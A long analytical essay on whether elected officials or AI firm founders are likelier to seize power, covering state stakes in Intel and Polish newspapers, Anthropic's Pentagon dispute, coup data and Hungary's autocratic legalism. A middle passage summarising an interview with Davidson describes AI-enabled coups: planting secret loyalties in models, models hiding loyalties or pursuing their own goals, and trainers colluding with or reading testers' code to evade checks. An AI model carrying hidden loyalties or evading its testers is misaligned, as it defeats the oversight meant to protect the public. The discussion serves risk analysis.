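In Poland, the government gained influence over newspapers through an ordinary corporate purchase. Orlen, an oil company, agreed in December 2020 to buy Polska Press, which published most of the country's regional daily newspapers, from its German owner. The state held only about 27.5% of Orlen, but the company's rules capped nearly every other shareholder at 10% of the votes, so the government in effect chose its managers. Orlen gave commercial reasons for the purchase, including access to data on Polska Press's many online readers.

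The sale closed in March 2021. Poland's human rights ombudsman had appealed against it, and in April a court ordered Orlen not to exercise its rights as owner while it considered the appeal. Orlen replaced managers and editors anyway, and within about a year most of the dailies had new editors in chief. The court rejected the appeal in 2022, when a ruling for the ombudsman would have come too late to prevent most of these changes.

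Journalists and editors had to leave before these companies changed, and their departures showed the public what was happening. A chatbot has no famous presenter to dismiss, and managers can change its answers in an afternoon by rewriting its standing instructions. Outsiders can detect a change by asking the model the same questions before and after, but only if they pick questions whose answers have changed.

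### The US government's stake in Intel

Intel, the American chipmaker, was short of money in 2025. The Biden administration had awarded it billions under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, but Intel had received only about $2.2 billion when the Trump administration held up the rest. On 7 August Trump demanded that Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his Chinese investments. Tan visited the White House four days later and kept his job.

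On 18 August David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, offered Intel the held-up money in return for about a tenth of the company. Intel's notes of the call emerged in a shareholder's lawsuit. Shapiro told the finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, and warned that refusing would have consequences he couldn't predict. According to the notes, he also urged the board to consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration, including help with customers. Intel signed on 22 August, 15 days after Trump's demand.

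The shareholder, Richard Paisner, calls this extortion. He also says the law firm advising the board had a conflict of interest because it had promised the president free legal work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*. Intel's lawyers answer that there was some negotiation and that the deal released the money at once. Both accounts could be true, since a company that badly needs cash may benefit from a deal it had no real freedom to refuse.

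On paper the stake gives officials very little. Intel announced it as passive ownership of 9.9%, with no board seat and no special right to information. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator, sets out how the Commerce Department must vote. It has to support the board's nominees and proposals and oppose everything else, unless the law requires otherwise. It may vote as it likes on three kinds of question:

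- actions by Intel that would breach the agreement;
- attempts to end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government;
- anything that would seriously hinder Intel in carrying out the agreement.

This arrangement protects Intel's directors from the company's other shareholders. If those shareholders cast 60% of their votes, rival candidates would need about 59% of those votes to beat the board. But the protection may disappear if the rivals want to break with Washington, and the directors know that the government can hurt the company in ways other than voting. Intel warned investors in the same notice that no other agency had promised to leave the deal alone, and that Commerce could amend the terms by itself to comply with later federal law.

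When the government took its stake in Intel, it also gave up the right to withhold payment if the company didn't build. The original grants depended on milestones such as finishing a factory or reaching a production target. Kasanmascheff, in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, reports that the two sides dropped these milestones for the accelerated money, $5.7 billion of which Intel received at the closing on 27 August 2025. In return, Commerce got shares that it had promised to vote as the board wished.

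According to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), a column hostile to the deal, the government's Intel shares were worth about $11 billion when Intel signed, $61.7 billion at their peak in June 2026 and $27.1 billion at the start of December. Part of the stake is in escrow, and Intel hands over those shares as it receives money for a separate military chip programme. The ban on selling the rest expired in late August 2026, so Commerce may now sell them through broad public offerings. Commerce also holds an unused warrant for roughly another 5%, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories.

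The president has also acquired a personal financial interest in Intel. Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size* describes ethics filings showing that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says the assets are in a trust that his children manage. But a president who gains when Intel's shares rise has a personal reason to favour the company over its competitors. OpenAI's reported plan for government stakes in every leading AI company would extend that problem to the whole industry.

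### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government owned no part of Anthropic when the two clashed in 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that its Claude models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the firm a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon made that official in early March 2026. Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, writes that military contractors must now certify that they don't use Anthropic's models in their defence work, and that Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive this designation. A court in California blocked the administration's attempt to enforce a broader ban on Claude.

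In August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (quoted in Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But the Pentagon had made a parallel designation under another law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. The court held that the issue was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and didn't question the company's good intentions (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, though other agencies may use it. Anthropic had built a version called Claude Gov for national security work, but it kept both limits.

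### What held the officials back?

American officials did meet resistance. A federal judge found that the Pentagon had broken the law, Anthropic kept its limits, a shareholder took Intel's board to court, and newspapers reported all of it. Someone who trusts American institutions could reasonably argue that the cases from Russia, Turkey and Poland are poor guides to what would happen to a frontier AI firm in California.

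The courts gave Anthropic a partial victory. Lin found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports, and her order still stands. But the law she ruled on requires something close to malice, such as sabotage by an adversary. The appeals court applied a broader law, which covers "any person" able to deny or disrupt the technology, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Officials who can use either law need only one to hold up in court. Karen Henderson, the dissenting judge, thought that an open and honest restriction was not the kind of risk Congress had in mind. Anthropic is considering a further appeal.

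The Pentagon has a serious argument. The majority held that it could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to fail at military tasks the contract allowed. A private company that could secretly disable an army's software would be dangerous, and a chief executive planning a coup would want that power. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and there is no evidence that it would sabotage anything or that officials wanted Claude to help them hold on to power. The ruling still matters beyond this case because it allows the Pentagon to treat a model's built-in refusals as a reason to exclude its maker. If AI systems take over work from people who could have refused to do it, the models' refusals are one of the few substitutes for theirs.

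Litigation over the other cases has achieved less. Paisner sued Intel's board, but by the end of November 2026 the suit had not made the government give up its shares. In Russia's case, the European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities had detained Gusinsky to make him sell NTV. It awarded him 88,000 euros in costs and expenses (RFE/RL 2004). By then Gazprom had run the network for three years.

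Congress has done little about the government's stakes in companies. Only one of the four federal agencies that hold them, the Development Finance Corporation, has clear legal authority to own shares, and no agency keeps a full list, according to Asianet Newsable. When the government bought shares in banks after the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a special inspector general to watch over them. The Democrats will control the next Congress and could do something similar. But Tevi Troy, a presidential historian cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers*, expects Trump to court business leaders more as a result, because he can make deals with them without Congress.

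Investors were even less of a restraint. Nvidia gained nearly $1 trillion in market value in a day when its board brought Huang back at the urging of Trump and Vice President JD Vance, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*. Shareholders wanted Huang back and didn't much mind who arranged it. Investors punish interference that reduces profits, so they may well reward an official who captures a firm and then sends it government contracts.

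Publicity didn't embarrass the officials either, since Trump boasted of having paid nothing for the Intel shares and took credit for Huang's return. Publicity may still matter at elections, but it depends on someone keeping a record and someone else forcing its release. The first reports of Shapiro's warning appeared in June 2026, about ten months after he gave it, and only because Intel had taken notes and a shareholder had sued. A classified contract for an AI system might never lead to such a lawsuit.

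The outcomes probably differed mainly because some companies needed more from the government than others. Intel was waiting for billions in grants and gave in within days. Nvidia had plenty of money, but it needs government permission to sell its advanced chips in China, and it had already agreed to pay the government up to 25% of some of those sales. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business, but it had many other customers, and its record stock market listing came less than two months after the appeals court ruled against it. A frontier firm that got most of its revenue from military contracts, or needed a government licence for each new model, would have found it much harder to keep those two limits.

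## Who is the likelier power seeker, an elected official or a company founder?

Judging by history, an elected official is much more likely to seek power than a company founder. Since 1945, dozens of elected leaders have broken the law to stay in office or to disable the courts and legislatures that limited them, and most succeeded. No company founder has seized a modern democracy. But hardly any founder has had the means to try, so this record is a poor guide to a world in which a firm's AI systems could do the work of an army or a civil service.

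### How often do leaders overreach?

An ordinary coup removes the person in office, so elected presidents appear in coup datasets mainly as targets. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), one of the standard datasets, covers illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the head of state. It counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Cline Center's larger *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Excluding conspiracies, about 54% of attempts succeeded. Soldiers lead most coups (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026, *Coup leaders*), and nearly three-quarters of attempts happen in dictatorships (Timoneda).

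In a self-coup, the incumbent breaks the law to extend his power, for example by sending troops to close the legislature. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, who helped build the Colpus dataset of coups, wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that democratically elected leaders had attempted 46 self-coups since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. A third of the 46 took place in the latest ten years, which averages a little under 2% per year for each of the world's roughly 87 democracies, though the risk varies widely among them.

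Their list includes Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. It leaves out Bolivia's Evo Morales because the procedure that let him run again, a 2017 court ruling, was constitutional. In the latest case, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024 and soldiers tried to enter the National Assembly. The 190 members present, 18 of them from his own party, voted unanimously to end martial law, and he gave way within hours. According to GIGA, a German research institute, Yoon had loyalists in crucial military commands, and a less amateurish attempt might have worked.

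Other researchers get quite different totals because they define self-coups differently and include dictators. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) combined eight datasets with his own research and verified 147 cases between 1950 and 2022. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, a study of leaders who took or kept office by coup, cites Zhu's count of 106 attempts between 1945 and 2020, 86 of them successful.

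Many leaders stay past their term limits without openly breaking the law. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) studied every country they could with presidential term limits, from 2000 to August 2018. They found 234 occasions, in 106 countries, when a president's last permitted term was due to end. About a third of the presidents who reached that point tried to stay, and outside the strongest democracies about half tried. Leaders who had first come to power through democratic elections made 46 of the 60 recorded attempts.

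None of those leaders simply ignored the constitution. Forty tried to amend it, and about 60% of them succeeded. Others had judges reinterpret the term limit, restarted the count of terms under a new constitution, postponed the election or installed a successor they hoped to control. Courts stopped only one attempt, in Colombia, and helped in 30% of the successful ones. Popular resistance caused most of the failures.

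The three American presidents whose last terms ended in this period all left on time. The study's threshold for an attempt is also fairly low. A proposal could count without reaching a vote, as long as the president took concrete steps and caused unrest, though Trump's jokes about a third term did not count.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline Center | Coups, leaving out conspiracies | 1945 to early 2026 | 880 | 54% |
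| Asia Times (Chin and Wright) | Self-coups by elected leaders | 1945 to 2024 | 46 | Over 80% |
| *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (Zhu's data) | Self-coups by any leader | 1945 to 2020 | 106 | 81% |
| Versteeg and colleagues | Evasion of presidential term limits | 2000 to 2018 | 60 | 67% |

The success rates probably overstate leaders' chances in a country like the United States, because leaders tend to try when they expect to win, and most of these attempts took place where courts and parties were already weak.

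Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls the slowest route executive aggrandisement. An elected leader weakens the checks on his power one after another, often through legislation, friendly judges or referendums, so that each step looks lawful. Cleary and Ozturk, in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown*, describe leaders who took control of state bureaucracies, jailed opponents and persecuted opposition parties in this way. Bermeo found that aggrandisement had become more common since the Cold War, while ordinary coups and self-coups by elected leaders, such as Fujimori's in Peru, had become rarer. Her supplementary list has 13 coups in democracies between 1990 and 2014, none of them in a rich, long-established democracy.

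Chin and Wright found a record decade for self-coups. Her finding can also be right, because most of that decade came after she wrote.

Executive aggrandisement does not happen on a single date, so researchers measure it through ratings. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg asks thousands of country experts to score each country's democracy. Its annual survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), found 44 countries becoming less democratic in 2025 and only 18 becoming more democratic. In 2005, 12 countries were becoming less democratic. A country joins the list when yearly falls of more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 add up to more than 0.1. The list therefore includes countries that had military coups as well as countries whose elected leaders never broke a law.

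The United States, where most of the leading AI firms are based, is among the 44. Since 2000 only six countries have had a larger one-year fall, five through military coups and one through a self-coup. The score for the legislature's power to check the president fell by a third in 2025, while the scores for elections held steady. These scores are expert judgements made soon after the events, but officials have a long record of overreach even if the scores are heavily discounted.

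### When companies had armies

Some companies once governed territory. Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman call them "company-states" in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), because they sought profit for their investors but also had powers that normally belong to governments. The English and Dutch East India Companies, founded in 1600 and 1602, could make treaties, wage war and administer justice. The English company defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, began collecting the province's taxes in 1765, and eventually had an army of about 200,000 men.

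These companies were willing to rule. But their home governments had granted them the right to use force by charter, and Parliament later brought the English company under its control. The companies also conquered foreign countries, and none tried to overthrow its home government, which had a stronger navy and could cancel its charter.

Perhaps the closest thing to a founder's coup happened in Honduras in 1911. Samuel Zemurray, who had built a banana business, helped pay for a ship, weapons and mercenaries for the exiled former president Manuel Bonilla. Bonilla returned to power and granted Zemurray land and tax concessions. Honduras was poor and unstable, and a small armed band could decide who governed it.

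Zemurray later ran the United Fruit Company, which owned a great deal of land in Guatemala. From 1952 the elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, expropriated much of the company's unfarmed land and offered compensation based on the low value it had declared for tax. United Fruit lobbied hard against him in Washington. In June 1954 an armed force under Carlos Castillo Armas invaded, and Árbenz resigned.

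The US Central Intelligence Agency had organised, armed and paid that force. Historians still disagree about how much United Fruit mattered. Piero Gleijeses, in *Shattered Hope* (1991), puts much more weight on Washington's fear of communism. Within days of Árbenz's fall, the US Justice Department also brought an antitrust case against United Fruit, which would be surprising if the company had been giving the orders. In any case, United Fruit had a motive, money and influential friends, but the overthrow still needed a government's weapons.

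### Have founders lacked the means or the will?

Founders are absent from the coup record partly because of how coups are defined. Powell and Thyne count plots by soldiers and other elites within the state, so a founder who took over a country from outside would not fit. A businessman who wants to rule can also run for office, as Silvio Berlusconi did in Italy after building a television empire and Thaksin Shinawatra did in Thailand after founding a telecoms company. If either had closed the legislature as prime minister, he would have been recorded as an incumbent. Some of the most ambitious founders therefore stop being counted as founders before anyone can see what they would do with more power.

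Founders of frontier AI firms are very few, and their firms are young. If, for illustration, each of ten founders had a 5% chance of attempting a large-scale unlawful act, there would still be about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of them would try. A clean record among so few people therefore can't rule out that some of them are dangerous.

The historical record still has some value, however. Very rich people have been able to hire armed men for centuries, and in weak states some of them could have done what Zemurray did. Few did, probably because lobbying, lawsuits and campaign donations get a founder most of what he wants, such as lower taxes and fewer rules, at much less risk. The worry is that AI could make a coup easy and safe enough to be a realistic alternative to lobbying.

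### What pushes each of them, and what stands in the way?

When an elected leader's term ends, he loses the office, the staff and often some protection from prosecution, and he may be able to keep them only by breaking the rules. A founder with special voting shares has no such deadline. Musk, for example, can lawfully run SpaceX for as long as he likes, so he has less reason to seize power than a term-limited president does. However, nobody gets a scheduled chance to replace him.

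In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan interviews Davidson, the lead researcher on Forethought's study of such coups. Davidson thinks it quite likely that heads of AI firms will use their systems to gain a bit more power here and there. He gives the example of Musk, who he says has changed the instructions of xAI's Grok so that it promotes political views Musk likes. Davidson is much less sure that an executive would do something as egregious as planting a secret loyalty.

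Filan gave another reason to think founders would hold back. A founder who can train a model to hide its loyalty to him knows that models can hide their loyalties, so he should worry that it is really pursuing its own goals. Filan added that the heads of AI firms have comfortable lives, and that a one-in-twenty chance of handing the world to a rogue AI is a large risk to take for a coup. Davidson was unconvinced because a firm willing to release the model to the public has already accepted that risk, and it might have private tests that the model had never learned to pass. But he granted that a plotter would need to put his AI systems into the military faster than his rivals did, and that a founder who feared losing control of them would hesitate.

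Officials have the clearer opportunity to seize power because they already command force and have legal authority. Davidson relies on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid shooting each other, so they side with whoever they think will win. A tenth of an army can prevail if it captures the radio station and convinces the rest that everyone else has already joined. A president has an advantage because soldiers obey him every day and expect each other to keep doing so, while a founder would have to create that expectation from nothing.

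A president can openly ask for military AI that obeys him, but a founder would have to keep his plan secret for years. Davidson points out that five years after a firm trained a disloyal model, someone might invent a better test, run it on a stored copy and expose the scheme. He also doubts that one general-purpose model would control every drone and robot. An army would probably use hundreds of specialised systems from many contractors. Military reviewers already worry about Chinese infiltration of the AI firms, so they would be looking for tampering.

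The founder's advantage is that his firm has exclusive access to its newest models by default, while a president would have to intervene heavily in their development to get the same access. Officials may also be unable to inspect the systems they buy, and their command of armed forces gives them much less power if those forces depend on software that only the founder's staff understand.

Several people inside an AI firm could plant a loyalty in its models. Davidson was asked whether the heads of safety teams would be well placed to do this, and answered that the staff who run the last stages of training, which shape a model's personality and aims, would be better placed, especially if they colluded with the people who test it. They might not need to collude if they could read the testers' code.

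Elections select people who want power badly enough to campaign for it. They weed out some who can't work with allies, but they don't reliably weed out those who will later refuse to leave, as the 46 elected leaders in the term-limit study show. Founders are screened even more loosely, because investors choose people who can build a valuable company. Only a few people lead frontier AI firms, so a great deal depends on the character of each. Averages are more informative about elected officials because there are thousands of them.

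On accountability, the founder is the safer risk, at least for now. The government can prosecute him, and he can't appoint the prosecutors or pardon himself, whereas an American president appoints the attorney general and can pardon his helpers. The constraints on a president are mostly political. Chin and Wright found that self-coups usually failed when party allies and military commanders deserted the leader, and that leaders whose self-coups failed rarely stayed in office for long.

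Both restraints work only if someone notices the attempt to gain power. Versteeg and colleagues think that constitutional amendments to extend term limits often fail because they are public and give the opposition something to mobilise around. Leaders who instead asked judges to reinterpret the limits succeeded in five cases out of six, though the sample is small and those leaders usually controlled their courts. An instruction buried in a model's training would be harder to detect than an amendment or a court ruling. Secrecy would help a founder most, but it would also help an official who had quietly adopted obedient AI in the tax office and the police.

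### An illustration with invented numbers

The chance that someone takes unlawful power is *w* × *m* × *s*, where *w* is the chance that he wants it, *m* is the chance that he has the means if he wants it, and *s* is the chance that he succeeds if he tries with those means. The figures below, which are made up, compare the head of government in an established democracy with the founder of the leading AI firm over the same ten years.

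| | Head of government | Founder | Founder's figure needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants unlawful power (*w*) | 10% | 10% | Impossible (133%) |
| Has the means (*m*) | 50% | 3% | 40% |
| Succeeds (*s*) | 40% | 50% | Impossible (667%) |
| All three | 2% | 0.15% | |

The head of government is about 13 times likelier than the founder to take power unlawfully. The founder would still be the less likely of the two even if he were certain to want power (a 1.5% chance of taking it) or if any attempt he made were certain to succeed (0.3%). Only a change in his means could reverse the ranking on its own. If his chance of having the means to take power rose from 3% to more than 40%, because his firm had pulled far ahead or the army had come to depend on its models, he would become the likelier of the two.

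Willingness to seek power matters again once the means are less rare. With a 10% chance of having the means (*m*), the founder would match the official if his chance of wanting power (*w*) rose to 40%. If many power seekers are opportunists, as Forethought's researchers believe, better means would also raise *w*. If having the means doubled the founder's *w* to 20%, he would need only a 20% chance of having them to match the official.

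AI could also strengthen the official. If it raised his chance of having the means from 50% to 80%, his total would rise to 3.2% and the founder's threshold to 64%. Adding more founders changes less than one might expect. If the means consist of a long lead over every rival, only one founder at a time can have them, so the important figure is the chance that any firm gets such a lead.

The result depends on the starting numbers. Someone who thinks that modern democracies almost never let a leader overstay could cut the official's chance of success from 40% to 4%. The founder would then need only a 4% chance of having the means to take power to match the official's risk. That reader would be relying on soldiers, judges and party colleagues to keep refusing to let leaders overstay.

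### Where Davidson and others disagree

Davidson told Filan that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10%, but called the number "very made up". He described roughly two uncertain steps at about 40% each, which comes to 16%, then said the estimate should perhaps be higher because either a firm or the executive branch could carry out a coup. He did not give separate odds for a firm and the executive branch. In countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, he thinks the ruler is the obvious danger because the ruler is already partway to total control.

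Davidson's ranking within a democracy depends on the method of seizing power. Forethought's summary of the study names the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk for secret loyalties, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. When he spoke to Filan, Davidson put more emphasis on how hard it would be for a firm to hide such a loyalty, and thought a head of state could more easily get AI that openly obeys him. He saw considerations on both sides and did not settle the matter. These positions are compatible, but he is hard to quote for either answer.

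Few others have compared the two directly. Schneier and Sanders worry mostly about companies and the R Street Institute mostly about officials, but neither estimates the odds. Political scientists know much more about officials than about founders, but they disagree about how safe old democracies are. Chin and Wright say that self-coups typically don't happen in countries like the United States, whose long history of democracy has built up "democratic capital", though their own list includes an American attempt. Davidson thinks mature democracies resist military coups well but have lately looked much weaker against leaders who dismantle checks from within, as in Hungary. Nord and colleagues compare the speed of America's democratic decline with that of some coups.

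Chin and Wright's optimism depends on people who can refuse to support a power grab, including the party colleagues who voted against Yoon, the commanders who defect and the crowds who make those commanders nervous. If obedient AI replaced soldiers and officials, a president or a founder would face much less of the resistance that stopped Yoon.

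## What happens to a government check when the government changes?

A law that gives officials a check on AI firms usually outlasts the officials who asked for it. Four or five governments may hold that check over twenty years, though the legislators who vote for it tend to imagine the current one using it. Few such checks belong to a named person. The golden share in U.S. Steel is a partial exception, because Trump holds some of its powers by name while he is president and federal departments take them over afterwards.

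If each election has a 10% chance of bringing in someone willing to abuse the check, the chance that at least one of five elections does so is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). With a 5% chance per election, the figure is 23%, and with a 20% chance it is 67%. Pressing a firm to make its chatbot more favorable to one party would count as abuse, so 10% may be too low for some countries.

### What the 41% leaves out

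Elections also remove abusers, whereas a founder with special voting shares may keep control for decades. If a founder stays for twenty years and also has a 10% chance of being an abuser, the expected length of his abuse is two years (10% of 20). The expected length is the same for a government check that passes through five four-year terms, each with an independent 10% chance of abuse. But there is a 41% chance that officials abuse the check at least once, usually for one term, and only a 10% chance that the founder abuses his control, which would last the full twenty years. Most countries would find one bad term easier to recover from, so rotation is an advantage.

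That comparison assumes that an abuser faces a fair election at the end of his term. But he might use the check to help himself stay in office, for example by tilting what chatbots tell voters. If he has an 80% chance of winning each later election, the expected length of abuse doubles to about four years out of twenty. If he never loses, it is more than five years. The chance of getting at least one abuser is 41% in every case. So the harm depends less on how often voters elect an abuser than on how much the check helps him stay in office.

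The sum also treats a president who wins a second term as a fresh draw, so 41% is too high for countries that often re-elect their leaders. But a stronger check makes office more attractive to people who would misuse it, which could raise the 10%. Legislators can also look at today's founders before deciding how far to trust them, whereas nobody knows who will be president in 2046. Founders can change over twenty years, though, and one who retires may pass his votes to someone the public has never judged.

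### Autocratic legalism

Executive aggrandisement, the step-by-step weakening of checks by an elected leader, usually works through the law. *Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) uses its title phrase for leaders who win an election and then use their mandate, together with constitutional and legal change, to pursue an illiberal agenda. Javier Corrales had coined the phrase to describe Hugo Chávez's rule in Venezuela. Scheppele's first warning sign is a sustained attack on the institutions meant to check the leader.

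These leaders mostly keep the institutions they inherit and put them to new uses. They rarely jail their critics. Instead, an opponent loses his job, an inspector finds a small violation in his building, or a businessman is pressured to sell his company. Each of these could pass for bad luck, and few courts recognise a right to be free of them. *Autocratic legalism*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, adds that a checklist of warning signs can miss such a country because its courts still function, even if the government chose some of the judges in dubious ways.

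Leaders can also defend each change by pointing to a respectable democracy that has the same rule. Scheppele gives the example of election law. American states draw electoral districts for party advantage, but they must keep the districts nearly equal in population. Germany lets district populations vary by 15% either way, but shares out seats in proportion to the national vote. A government that copies both practices without either safeguard can steal an election.

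A government could easily assemble a law on AI firms in the same way. Governments already license drugs and nuclear plants, hold golden shares in defence companies and classify military contracts. A minister could cite a good precedent for each power while leaving out the court review or legislative oversight that kept it tolerable elsewhere.

### Hungary, 2010 to 2026

Scheppele's main case is Hungary. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68% of the seats in parliament with 53% of the vote. Parliament had only one chamber, and a single two-thirds vote was enough to amend the constitution. Fidesz used its majority to write a new constitution, which no other party supported.

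| Lever | Did it exist before 2010? | What Orbán's majority did |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | Yes, by a single two-thirds vote | Replaced the constitution |
| The constitutional court | Yes | Added judges of its own choosing |
| The lower courts | Yes | Cut the retirement age, which opened up nearly half of the court presidencies |
| Broadcast licensing | Yes, under a board with opposition nominees | Gave it to a new authority with nine-year terms |
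| Review of media mergers | Yes | Let the government exempt deals it called strategic |
| Public-interest trusts | No | Created them and gave them most state universities |

The media authority was a new body with mostly old powers. In 2010 parliament merged the broadcasting and telecoms regulators, and the prime minister picked a former Fidesz politician to head the new authority for nine years. Parliament elected the members of its media council, also for nine years, and all of them owed their seats to Fidesz votes. The council could now fine newspapers and websites as well as broadcasters. But when it wanted Klubrádió, a talk station critical of the government, off the air, it used its old power over broadcasting licences. In 2020 it refused to renew the station's licence, citing paperwork breaches, and Klubrádió lost its frequency in February 2021.

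Orbán's majority added the merger exemption to competition law in his first term. In 2018, owners friendly to the government gave more than 400 newspapers, websites and stations to a single foundation, and the government used the exemption to spare the deal from review.

From 2019, and on a large scale from 2021, Hungary's government moved state universities into new public-interest trusts, which it gave buildings and, in some cases, company shares. It chose the first trustees, who included serving ministers and other Fidesz politicians. Their terms had no end date, and the board filled its own vacancies. A constitutional amendment meant that a later government would need a two-thirds vote in parliament to change the rules.

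Most of the tools Orbán used in office already existed in 2010, but his majority designed much of what it built to survive an election defeat. It lengthened terms, let boards choose their own members and required a two-thirds vote to change some laws. This is a problem for anyone designing a check on AI firms, because the same devices are the usual way to make a body independent. For example, the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors also choose their own successors. A board like this protects whoever appoints its first members, and it protects the founders of a careful company and a party that expects to lose an election equally well.

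Fidesz won again in 2014, 2018 and 2022, then lost in April 2026 after sixteen years in power. In the earlier calculation, this counts as voters bringing in one abuser, who then survived three elections. He had rewritten the election rules before the 2014 vote, so we can infer little from those three wins about how often voters would have kept him under the old rules.

### Would an autocrat have created the powers anyway?

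If a would-be autocrat can pass whatever laws he needs, refusing to create a check on AI firms does not protect the public from him, and it leaves the public without the check's protection against founders.

The value of refusing depends on the chance, *q*, that he gets the power without help. If nobody has created the check in advance, the risk at each election falls from 10% to 10% × *q*. Over five elections, the chance of abuse is then 38% if *q* is 90%, barely below the original 41%, and 14% if *q* is 30%.

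For Hungary, *q* was close to 100%. The objection is right there, because a party that can rewrite the constitution on its own can give itself any power its predecessors did not leave it. Poland's government, elected in 2015, had a majority but could not amend the constitution alone. In 2017 it proposed three bills to take control of the courts, and after large protests the president vetoed two of them. He signed revised versions that December, so the vetoes delayed those changes by only a few months. Yet the same government gained most of the country's regional newspapers without a vote in parliament, because it already controlled Orlen, the oil company that bought them.

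In the United States, a new power over AI firms would have to pass both houses of Congress, and most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. A president would usually need some of his opponents' votes, so *q* is much lower there, and a power already in law is worth more to him.

An existing power saves time even for a government strong enough to pass new laws. Orbán could change any law, but he still needed three years to capture the constitutional court. Time would matter more if AI systems improve quickly and a firm's lead lasts only months. A president who had to wait a year for a statute might lose the chance to block or steer the leading firm's next release, which an existing power would let him do on his first day in office.

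It also gives him legal cover. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon centered on two laws that Congress had passed for other reasons, and the broader one survived in court. Without such a law, the Pentagon's lawyers, its contractors and the judges would all have had an easy reason to say no. People who would refuse an openly illegal order often carry out a legally doubtful one if a statute can be cited for it.

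Sometimes a government can use an existing power without holding a vote. Quiet use of that power gives opponents much less to rally against than a proposed law does, such as an amendment to term limits. A bill to close critical broadcasters would bring large protests, but a broadcaster losing its licence over paperwork gets little news coverage.

A good reply in favor of careful legislation is that a narrow law can reduce officials' power. Even without a law, they already have plenty of informal leverage over firms, as Intel and Nvidia found. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Several justices stressed that Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and had declined. A statute that let officials delay a dangerous release, but expressly barred them from dictating a model's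 political answers or choosing a firm's executives, would give a court similar evidence of the limits Congress intended. A vague statute that invoked the "public interest" would instead help officials justify such interference.

### Can an American commission be independent of the president?

The usual American answer to this problem was a commission whose members the president could not dismiss over policy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), created in 1914, has five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three from one party. By law a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both remaining Democrats, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

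On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled a precedent from 1935 and held that anyone who exercises the president's executive power must be removable by him at will. Under the ruling, the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court. Chief Justice Roberts rested much of the argument on accountability, reasoning that with one president in charge, voters know whom to blame and vote out. Hungary's media council, whose members serve nine-year terms, is a reason to take that argument seriously, because terms that outlast a government can also keep its allies in office.

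The ruling's effect goes well beyond the FTC. Congress has given similar protection to more than two dozen multi-member agencies, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. The law firm Sidley's post on the ruling, *The End of the Independent Agency*, lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one of these agencies. The commission licenses reactors and is probably the nearest existing model for a body that licenses AI systems. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law expert at Columbia University, thinks the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

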